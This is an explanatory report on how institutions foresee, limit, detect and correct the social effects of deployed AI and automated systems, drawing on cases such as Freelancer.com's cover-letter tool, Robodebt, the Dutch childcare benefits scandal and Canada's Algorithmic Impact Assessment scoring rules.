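# Governance competence in AI deployment: impact assessment, staged release and monitoring

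## What is governance competence, and where did the idea come from?

Governance competence is the ability of an institution (a government, a regulator or a company) to foresee, limit, detect and correct the social effects of deploying AI systems. The idea rests on the claim that an AI system can do what its makers intended and still cause harm because of where people use it, how fast it spreads or whom it affects. If this is right, getting AI systems to behave as intended still leaves a lot of work that some institution must be able to do.

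On 19 April 2023 Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and freelancers bid for them, gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that writes a cover letter tailored to a job post. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than 5 million letters from before and after the launch. Using the tool increased a letter's similarity to the job post's wording by 1.31 standard deviations, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers had treated tailoring as evidence of a good candidate, and it became poor evidence once a tool could produce it at a click. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, so the launch harmed people who had no part in the decision to release it. Economists call this kind of harm an externality.

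The damage was modest, and much of it was a shift from some freelancers to others. Employers turned to reputation scores instead of letters, which probably favours established freelancers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, job completion or wages. The language model GPT-4 had also come out a month before the tool, so the tool may not account for the whole fall. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) fitted an economic model to data from the same website and simulated the extreme case, a market where letters carry no information. In that market, employers hire the ablest fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, but the total gain to employers and freelancers together falls by only 1%. The damage did not come from a malfunction, and a tool that wrote even better letters would have increased it.

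### The basic terms

- Deployment: putting an AI system to use on real people or real tasks, as distinct from building it. Freelancer.com deployed its tool on the day members could first click the button.
- Developer and deployer: the organisation that builds a model, and the one that uses it in a service or decision. A company that trains a language model is a developer, and a hospital that sorts referrals with it is a deployer.
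- Technical alignment: making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. A chatbot whose developer wants it to refuse requests for malware is aligned in that respect if it refuses however the user words the request.
- Impact assessment: a structured written examination of a system's likely effects, which an institution carries out before use and updates afterwards. A benefits office might set out, before switching on a fraud detector, whom it could wrongly flag and how those people could appeal.
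- Staged release: giving access to a growing set of users in steps, with a decision before each step. A developer might open a model to a hundred testers, then to paying customers, then to everyone, and be ready to stop at any point.
- Post-deployment monitoring: collecting evidence on use, incidents and wider effects once a system is in use. The hospital might count, month by month, the urgent referrals that its system ranked too low.

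Other sources use these terms differently. The European Union's AI Act uses the term "provider" where others say "developer", and the definition, in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*, also covers a firm that has someone else build a system and then sells it under its own name. Differences over "alignment" cause more confusion. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, defines it as a system's propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of society as a whole. By that definition, the cover-letter tool might count as misaligned, and the distinction between alignment and governance would be only a matter of wording. The narrower sense keeps two tasks separate. An engineer can test whether a tool writes the letter its user wanted, but no test of the tool alone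 will show what happens to a market when thousands of freelancers use it at once.

Each of the four abilities in the definition has a main tool. Impact assessment helps an institution foresee harm, and staged release limits harm by keeping the number of exposed people small while the effects are uncertain. Monitoring helps detect harm. Correcting it requires some form of rollback, which means withdrawing a released system or returning to an earlier version. An institution with three of the four abilities may still fail. For example, a regulator may detect a harm but have no power to stop it. Detection can also come late even when the data already exist. The fall on Freelancer.com appeared in the first month, in records the company already kept, but outside economists didn't publish it until two years later.

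"Governance competence" is not a standard term. Political scientists write about state capacity, a broader idea that also covers tasks such as collecting taxes. Lawyers write about regulatory capacity. Scholars of science and technology write about anticipatory governance and responsible innovation, and researchers on AI policy write about societal adaptation or resilience. These literatures overlap only partly, and few consider companies and governments together. They all address a problem that the philosopher of technology David Collingridge described in 1980.

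### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires knowing about them while people can still change the technology, which is seldom the case. Early on, change is easy, but nobody knows enough about the consequences to justify it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". The car was one of Collingridge's examples. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but impossible to foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Once the effects were plain, so many other things depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on the dilemma, adds a political reason: groups with an interest in a technology gather around it and obstruct control.

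Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, puts the argument in logical form. A society can try to control a technology either by predicting its consequences or by reacting to them as they unfold. On this argument, both approaches fail, because early forecasts are unreliable and the technology has grown rigid by the time society reacts.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless. Collingridge gave up on prediction and worked on how to keep a technology controllable once it is in use. Collingridge argued that people decide about new technologies under ignorance, when they cannot even list the possible outcomes, so they should prefer decisions that are easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake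 does little damage in the meantime, and they can undo the damage quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), list Collingridge's cautionary examples, including nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. All had long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure, which made errors slow and expensive to correct.

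Three AI governance tools fit those conditions closely. Monitoring helps an institution discover a mistake quickly, staged release limits the damage, and rollback lets the institution undo the mistake. All three address the late side of the dilemma by making change easier. Impact assessment addresses the early side because it is an attempt to learn a technology's effects sooner, and Collingridge would probably have expected little of it.

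Croy gives a good reason to keep forecasting anyway. Making mistakes easy to correct costs money, and an institution has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution from cars, because nobody knew that air pollution was the thing to monitor. Some mistakes are also too rare or too trivial to justify an expensive safeguard. Deciding where to spend therefore takes some ability to predict, which Collingridge denied that anyone has. Croy answers that with most technologies we are neither totally ignorant nor certain to learn too late, and that predictions about them can be reliable to a degree. This seems right, and it means that foresight and monitoring work together, since people can use even a rough forecast to decide what to monitor.

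*Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a study of European AI policy, suggests that the dilemma is perhaps nowhere more apparent than in AI. Software should be an easier case than cars because a company can switch off a feature in minutes, but doing so may not undo its effects. If Freelancer.com had withdrawn its tool, freelancers could still have turned to GPT-4, and employers would have had little reason to trust tailored letters again. Other systems are hard to withdraw because too much depends on them. Applications in healthcare, finance and education now rely on a small number of models, and Bengio and colleagues note that fixing a problem after deployment disrupts the operations that depend on the model. And nobody can recall a model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are already on other people's computers.

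The slowness of the law, which scholars call the "pacing problem", makes this worse. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes the problem as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Bengio and colleagues identify a further difficulty, the "evidence dilemma", in which waiting for firm evidence leaves people exposed but acting early can entrench rules that do not work. Because rules can become as hard to change as technologies, Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct applies to regulators too.

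### Earlier attempts to look ahead

The US government had begun trying to foresee such effects a decade before Collingridge's book. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement had to cover the action's likely effects, its unavoidable harms, and the alternatives. The duty was procedural, so an agency that had properly described the harm could still go ahead. Impact assessments for AI derive from this model.

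Congress went further in 1972 and set up the Office of Technology Assessment to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. It wanted to strengthen its position against the executive branch as much as to understand technology. Legislators had to judge programmes on testimony from the executive agencies that wanted to run them, and one member complained in the debate that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned". A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office, which set out options but did not recommend policies. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), the office produced about 750 assessments, papers and other publications in just over two decades, and its budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995.

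Congress stopped the funding that year, as part of a wider drive to shrink government. Critics' three main complaints were bias, slowness and duplication. A 1984 paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the office of slanting a study of President Reagan's missile defence plan, though it also praised the office's independence and quality control. Reports could take 18 months or more and sometimes arrived after the decision they were meant to inform. Duplication was the complaint that carried the most weight in 1995. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, written while the office was under threat, quotes the Senate Republican Policy Committee's view that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of its duties. Ron Packard, the representative who led the case for closure in the House, conceded that the office had done a good job.

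The duplication argument has not held up well. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor that eventually took on the work, produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, by the Congressional Research Service's count. The figure of 750 includes short papers, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide. The saving was not large either, and the Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (2024) calls it "largely symbolic". The complaint that the office was slow is more serious, especially for AI, because the best systems improve markedly within months. The office also had only the first of the four abilities. It could foresee and advise, but limiting or correcting anything was up to Congress.

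Congress never repealed the law that created the office, and people are still trying to revive it. In May 2025, 34 members of the House asked for $6 million to restore it, according to *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress*, a page by the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which supports the idea. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act fact sheet* (2026) instead proposes making the auditor's technology assessment office permanent, through a draft bill that still needed sponsors in July 2026. Lobbyists, companies and outside groups meanwhile supply much of the expertise, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*.

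Anticipatory governance was partly an attempt to spread foresight beyond a single office. David Guston, in *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), defines it as a capacity spread through society for managing emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". It has three components: foresight, which explores several possible futures; engagement, which involves the public; and integration, which brings both into the work of scientists and engineers. Guston developed the idea around the US government's nanotechnology programme, and critics objected that nanotechnology was too vague to govern and that the public knew almost nothing about it. Neither objection has much force for AI, which at least 700 million people were using every week by early 2026. But such wide use also means that the early period Guston had in mind is over for many systems, and the three components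 give less guidance on detecting and correcting harm once a technology is widespread.

Genus and Stirling observe that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say in it, but never explained how to identify them in advance or how to give them influence over more powerful interests. They found that later work on responsible innovation still struggled with both problems. On Freelancer.com, the people affected included freelancers who wrote their own letters, and someone listing stakeholders in April 2023 might not have thought to include them.

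## Can the social harms of an AI system be foreseen?

People can often foresee the kinds of social harm an AI system will cause, but predicting how large or how likely a harm will be is much harder. Some harms were unpredictable, and others were predictable but nobody looked for them. In other cases, people inside an institution foresaw the harm and the institution went ahead anyway, so a better forecasting method would not have helped.

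Probably nobody looked for the harm that Freelancer.com's cover-letter tool caused. Anyone who had asked what employers used the letters for could have predicted the direction of the effect, but its size would have been harder to predict. It is also hard to prove that a harm was unforeseeable, since someone may have guessed it. Better evidence on the limits of prediction comes from tests in which people commit to numerical predictions in advance.

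### Predicting the size of an effect

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023) ran a test of this kind during the first year of the pandemic, reported in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. It gave 86 teams of social scientists 39 months of past data and asked them to predict twelve measures of American society for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. The measures included life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for the two main parties, and racial and gender bias. It compared the teams' forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and with three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk (which starts from the latest figure and adds random changes) and a straight trend line.

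The social scientists beat all three statistical methods on one measure out of twelve, and did better than the public on four. Six months later the organisers supplied newer data and ran a second round with 120 teams, who beat all three methods on five measures, but their forecasts of political polarisation were clearly worse than the trend line. Only one of the best teams from the first round was among the best in the second, so luck probably explains some of the individual successes.

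These results are discouraging, but they don't settle whether experts can foresee the effects of an AI system. The pandemic made that year unusually hard to forecast. National averages also tend to move slowly, so it is difficult to beat a forecast of little change from last month. Assessing a new system is a different task, because it means predicting what will follow from a change the deployer is about to make. The tournament does suggest that an expert's numerical estimate of a society-wide effect deserves little weight if no data support it.

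Teams predicted more accurately if they had expertise in the particular subject, combined several disciplines, used simpler models and based their predictions on past data. Elaborate theory does not always improve on extending past trends. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, a purpose-built method predicted the answers to 60 survey questions with a mean squared error of 29.7, against 32.7 for a benchmark, but extending existing trends also scored 29.7. Discussion seems to help if it has to end in agreement. In an experiment on online groups, *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online*, people made smaller errors when they had to reach a consensus on a forecast than when they made one alone, even when they had seen the same information from others.

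All of these improvements require a question with a checkable answer, and most also require a record of past outcomes, which a new AI system usually lacks.

Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, argue that accuracy is the wrong aim. If a developer foresees a harm and prevents it, the forecast turns out false even though the exercise succeeded. They would judge developers by how they looked for harms, whether they acted on what they found, and whether they had a plan for the harms they missed. This is a sensible way to judge the process, but developers still need estimates of likelihood because, as Croy argued, no institution has the resources to guard against everything.

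### Harms that nobody looked for

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, began requiring every paper to include a "broader impact" statement on the possible consequences of the work for society, good and bad. The requirement lasted a year and produced a large sample of what technical researchers write when they have to consider harm.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 statements. The average length was 169 words, about one short paragraph, though the longest, in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, ran to 4,337. In 10% of all papers and 25% of theory papers, authors in effect declined to write a statement, as the rules allowed for work with no foreseeable application. Authors also leaned towards the positive. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms of "negative"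 3.6 times, while "strength" and its synonyms appeared about twice as often as "limitation" and its synonyms.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements and sorted them by topic:

| Topic | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Privacy | 19.3% |
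| Environment | 10% |
| Work and productivity | 6.3% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |

The most common topic was a technical virtue. Authors who discussed social effects mostly wrote about bias and privacy, which were already well-known problems. Some repeated the organisers' suggested sentence that the work had no foreseeable societal consequence. Others predicted only that a malicious person might misuse the technology, which is true of most technologies and gives little guidance on what to do.

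Researchers may be able to foresee more than they wrote in these statements. Much of the work was abstract, and someone who proves a theorem about optimisation may have nothing useful to say about jobs. Researchers also gained little by describing the harm their own papers might do, and in a survey of 50 researchers that Nanayakkara and colleagues cite, most had spent less than two hours on the statement. The word counts also don't measure whether the predicted effects later occurred.

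NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist in 2021. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, still includes a checklist item on whether authors discuss "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts".

A more detailed set of questions seems to work better. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) gave 38 university students an 80-minute exercise in assessing an imaginary product, a realistic video chatbot. The students worked in teams of three or four, each playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of users. Half the teams assessed the chatbot as a general-purpose tool and half as a tool for screening job applicants. Each team filled in one of three real forms, from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, Canada's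 Treasury Board or Microsoft. Students listed their main worries before and after the assessment.

Half of the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent to protect. Several listed job losses or other effects on people who would never use the product, which no student had mentioned beforehand. Average concern about such systems rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale. The new worries closely matched the questions on the form each student used. Five students named stereotyping afterwards, and all five had used the Microsoft form, which asks about it. Worries about children came from students who used the US form, the only one with a question about people under 18.

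So a form can widen the list of harms, mainly by adding harms its designers had already thought of. Students also complained that the forms were vague, left out some kinds of impact and suited the general-purpose chatbot poorly, because its effects depend on what each customer does with it. The study was small, and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. They also had no comparison group that spent the 80 minutes talking without a form, and such a group might have thought of new harms too.

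The students made some of their best predictions without a form. Before the exercise began, students with the hiring product were already worrying that candidates would cheat or win by reciting the right keywords. This was in March 2023, a few weeks before Freelancer.com launched its cover-letter tool. The students' scenario differs in that applicants were gaming an employer's system, but in both cases applicants imitate the evidence that employers look for.

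Changing who writes the list of possible harms can also widen it. Katzman and colleagues imagine a US veterans' agency that offers a mental health chatbot to people waiting for a counsellor. Engineers might worry about wrong answers. Transgender veterans and social scientists might point out that the chatbot could handle some identities badly, and a wider group might ask whether managers would cite heavy use of the chatbot as a reason to cut counselling. The example doesn't test the method, but it shows that writing scenarios can help because following a system through a particular organisation draws attention to decisions that other people will make because the system exists. Katzman and colleagues recommend combining scenarios with user workshops and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

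Software can also suggest harms to developers while they work. Google researchers built such a tool, Farsight, for people designing applications on generative models. According to Katzman and colleagues, its users wanted it to suggest remedies as well. A tool like this makes it easy to produce a long list of harms, so the hard part becomes sorting them. Forms, scenarios, consultation and software prompts can all lengthen the list, but there is little reason to think that any of them improves estimates of how likely each harm is. For that, an institution needs data like those Australia had in 2015 but did not use, and the cheapest source is often a small trial of the system itself.

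### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, which began with pilots in 2015 and stopped raising debts by its original method in November 2019. It used simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, but it automated a decision about hundreds of thousands of people. It is exceptionally well documented because a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview of the scheme.

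The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the earnings recipients had reported to it with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, it told the recipient to go online and explain. If the recipient did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the system divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole year. Wherever this average was higher than the income the benefit rules allowed, the system recorded an overpayment and raised a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty, take the money from current benefits or tax refunds, and use debt collectors.

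Australian law sets benefits by what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging spreads this over all 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on the benefit. The calculation produces a false debt even though every figure used in it is accurate. The error affects people with irregular work, who are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

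Before Robodebt, Human Services had matched the same data but treated a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers for details. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 cases from three financial years with as little human involvement as possible. Most of an expected A$1.7 billion in savings depended on it. Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

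Officials saw the problem before launch. In late 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, asked its own staff for advice, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reproduces the replies. On 7 November a policy official wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation", that some debts would be too high, that the process could discourage people from appealing, and that the department could not defend such debts before a tribunal. The legal advice of 18 December was one sentence long and more cautious: a debt based on averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework".

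An internal Human Services analysis from the same month recorded that averaging increased the debts by 13.06%. Tenille Collins, an assistant director there, also had reservations about putting the proposal forward without testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

In February 2015 ministers received a brief saying that the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March the proposal for cabinet said that the plan needed no such change. The proposal left out averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

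The pilots that year gave Human Services a second chance to foresee the harm. Only about 40% of the people it wrote to made contact. Because the system averaged the income of anyone who did not respond, the department could have worked out that most people would end up with an averaged debt. It did not properly evaluate the pilots. In September 2016 it went from a limited release to about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

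By then the faults were public. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister about the errors from averaging, the unfair penalty, the difficulty of finding old records and the lack of help from staff. None of these points required rare expertise, and the council could probably have made most of them before launch, but Human Services had consulted no outside welfare groups. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended consulting such groups and frontline staff before making such changes.

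The scheme continued for almost three more years. Ministers attacked its critics. Social Services gave misleading explanations to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, and the Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system followed the law. In 2018 an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not allowed, and the department never had the draft finished. The government changed course only after two people took their debts to the Federal Court in 2019. It cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion, slightly more than it had hoped to save, and refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

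Those sums leave out much of the harm. A former nurse told Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) that A$11,500 disappeared from her bank account overnight, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. She said she then could not afford medical care for her daughter. The same article links the scheme to a number of suicides.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case shows a similar failure in a system that did use statistical profiling. The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards childcare and used a model to score applications for risk. The model raised the scores of applicants who lacked Dutch nationality, and officials examined the highest-scoring applications. Investigators also treated dual nationality as grounds for suspicion.

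From 2012, the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document wrongly or paid too little of their own share of childcare costs, according to NL Times' (2020) summary of the first parliamentary report. It stopped their allowance without giving reasons and demanded back what they had already received. It wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). One couple, described in Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), had to repay €1,500 a month, more than the mother earned. When they fell behind, penalties raised their debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and the authorities took their two daughters into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, according to the same article.

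The best-known internal warning came later than in Australia. In March 2017, about five years after the harsh treatment began, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. In August the National Ombudsman published a report criticising the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. Parliament's committee did not report until December 2020. An assessment before launch might have prevented the use of nationality, which is an obvious thing to check, but by 2017 it was more urgent for someone to act on the complaints.

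Correcting the model would not have been enough to prevent the harm. The first two conclusions of the second parliamentary inquiry, in the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), are that wrong choices in designing, introducing and applying legislation laid the basis for much of the misery, and that the state treated people who made a small mistake as fraudsters. A model that did not use nationality would still have sent some parents into a process where a missing document could ruin their home life. Someone who assessed only the model could have found the discrimination but missed why being flagged did so much damage.

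### Hindsight

People who know that something happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and public inquiries are prone to it because they start from a known disaster and search the files for warnings.

Robodebt shows how a warning can come to sound more certain when it is retold. The lawyers wrote in 2014 that averaging "may not be" consistent with the law. In a chapter sealed until 2026, the Royal Commission summarised the advice from Social Services as being that averaging was unlawful. That summary is not unreasonable, because the policy official had been blunter than the lawyers, but it omits the lawyers' caution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also found a document from October 2014 in which a Human Services official, having read the legislation, concluded that it allowed averaging. Two Social Services officials recalled thinking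 the proposal laughable or so bad that they wanted to swear, but neither had told Human Services this when they met. A fair-minded reader of the files in early 2015 would have found a serious legal doubt and no settled answer.

Still, part of the failure was foreseeable at the time. A serious legal doubt was reason enough to ask for a proper legal opinion, but somebody removed the doubt from the cabinet proposal instead. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that one official had intentionally misled Social Services while the proposal was being prepared in 2015, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the plan's development and later became prime minister. Being cleared of corruption does not mean that they exercised good judgement.

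Governments hold inquiries like the Australian and Dutch ones only after a scheme fails, so we cannot learn from them how often staff predict disaster and the scheme then works well. If most such warnings are false alarms, an institution that stopped for every one would deploy very little, but it could still check them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that proposals to cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and state whether the government's own solicitor has reviewed that advice and agrees with it. Checking Robodebt this way would have cost little. The government did not ask the Solicitor-General about averaging until 2019, and the answer led it to end the practice within about two months.

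## How does an impact assessment work, and does it change what is deployed?

In an impact assessment, the organisation behind an AI system answers a set of questions about it. In some schemes, the answers determine which safeguards the organisation must adopt. A few systems have changed during or after an assessment, but there is little evidence that assessments often stop or reshape a system without outside pressure. Nobody knows how often they do, because organisations keep many of the records private or never create them.

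Canada's scheme is a good place to start because the government publishes the scoring rules, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

### Canada's questionnaire

Since 2019 a government directive has required Canada's federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, when they automate an administrative decision such as whether to grant a permit. The duty also covers software that only helps an official decide. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide for departments, explains the scoring. There are 65 questions about risk, in six areas:

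| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

The project questions cover why the department wants to automate the decision and whether it needs new legal authority to do so, a question that Robodebt's planners avoided. The impact questions cover a decision's effects on people's rights, dignity, health and finances, how long those effects last, and whether anyone can reverse them. The data questions include whether the system uses personal information and how the department checks its accuracy.

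Data can add slightly more to the score than impact can. A system that scored the maximum for both its decision and its impact on people, but nothing elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36% of the total, and the rules would class it as moderate. Any real system would score some points elsewhere, but the weighting still captures risks from the data itself better than risks from how the data is used. Robodebt used ordinary tax and benefit records, and the harm came from what the department did with them.

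Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, are about "mitigation", the guide's term for what the department is doing to reduce the risks. Four, worth 10 points, are about whom the department consulted. The other 37 cover data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes keeping an audit trail, giving reasons for decisions and letting people appeal.

The final score, as a percentage of 169, puts the project at one of four levels: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that. At every level, a department must consult its lawyers before development starts, test the system, monitor the outcomes and give people a way to challenge decisions. Other duties, mainly review by outside experts and human involvement in decisions, increase with the level. When the directive began in 2019, systems at Levels I and II could make decisions without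 direct human involvement, but a human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. A Level III system also needed approval from the head of the department, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

Departments fill in the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, to check that their answers match the system they built. They publish the final results in English and French. After that they must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever they change what the system does or where they use it. The guide suggests more frequent reviews for systems at the two highest levels and for those that affect many people.

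### How one point can change the level

Suppose a department's answers to the risk questions add up to 90 of a possible 169 points. That is 53%, which puts the project at Level III. If the department also earns at least 80% of the 77 available mitigation points, which means 62 or more, the rules take 15% off its risk score. With 62 points, the risk score falls from 90 to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the project drops to Level II. With 61, the score stays at 90 and the project stays at Level III, as it would if the department had no safeguards at all. Under the 2019 duties, a human had to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II.

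For most projects, the mitigation score does not change the level. A project with 110 risk points starts at 65%, and the full reduction takes it to 55%, which is still Level III. The reduction moves a project from Level III to Level II only if its risk score is between about 86 and 100. Similar bands exist at the other two boundaries.

or, more exactly, just above them, because the reduction has to carry a score down across the line. For about three-quarters of possible risk scores, a department gets the same level with excellent safeguards as with none.

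Any scheme with levels will leave some projects just on the wrong side of a threshold. Canada's rules also have an all-or-nothing reduction, so a tiny difference in safeguards can lead to a large difference in duties. A reduction proportional to the mitigation score would remove this jump. The current rule gives a department with 61 points a good reason to add another safeguard, as its designers presumably intended, but it also gives the department a reason to interpret a question generously. Researchers could check for this by looking for a suspicious cluster of projects at 62 or 63 points in the published results.

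The reduction also does not depend on whether the safeguards match the risks. A department could score zero for consultation and still earn the reduction with 62 of the other 67 points. Robodebt's planners consulted no outside welfare groups, and under these rules that omission alone would not have disqualified them from the reduction.

The instruction for unknown answers is harder to defend. Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On mitigation questions this is cautious, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. On risk questions it makes a system look safer than the department knows it to be. If the department with 90 points could not answer questions worth six of them, its score would be 84, just under 50%, and the project would drop to Level II without any mitigation. Scoring unknown risks at the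 maximum would give departments a reason to find the answers.

The instruction makes some sense at the start of a project, when the design is unsettled and the department will have to answer again. It makes much less sense just before launch, when not knowing how a system could affect people is itself a reason for caution.

### The European duty and the international standard

The EU's AI Act has a similar duty in Article 27, the fundamental rights impact assessment. It falls on deployers of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, along with firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, the deployer must describe:

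- how, how often and for how long it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer then reports the results to a national regulator. The assessment has no score, so it has no threshold like Canada's where a small difference in score changes the duties, but no result automatically brings stricter duties either. Placing the duty on deployers makes sense because they know best how they will use a system. Article 27 weakens this advantage by letting a deployer rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the system's provider.

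Nobody has to carry out one of these assessments yet. The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the digital omnibus came into force six days earlier and delayed it. For systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and public benefits, the new date is 2 December 2027. The amending regulation, as published by the Council of the EU (2026), attributes the delay to technical standards and national enforcement authorities not being ready on time. *AI Omnibus*, a page by ECNL, a European civil society group that opposed the delay, warns that providers will probably rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline.

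Providers have a reason to do so. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Public authorities have a separate deadline for older systems, which *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a commentary on the original proposal by the law firm Kennedys, gave as 2 August 2030.

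The omnibus also makes the assessment easier to write. Deployers often have to carry out a data protection impact assessment under EU privacy law, and they may now copy or cite its relevant parts in the fundamental rights assessment. The EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire template and an automated tool to help fill it in. Fazlioglu, in *Rewriting the rules of AI*, describes these changes as "greater allowances" for deployers.

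Reusing an assessment saves work where it overlaps with the new one, but it may carry over a narrow view of the risks. Someone who had assessed Robodebt only for data protection could have found the records accurate and secure and still missed the averaging error.

Organisations outside these laws can follow ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary international standard published in 2025. It gives guidance on when and how to assess an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society, and what to write down. An organisation that follows it decides for itself what to do about the findings. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for managing AI, including an impact assessment, and organisations can seek certification under it. A customer could therefore require certification in a contract, which would give the voluntary standards some force.

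### New York City's bias audits

The EU's assessments have not begun and ISO/IEC 42005 is recent, so evidence on whether such duties work has to come from elsewhere. The best-studied case is New York City's Local Law 144, which imposes a narrower duty. Since July 2023 it has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated tools they use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. A bias audit tests whether a system's outputs differ between groups. The employer must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

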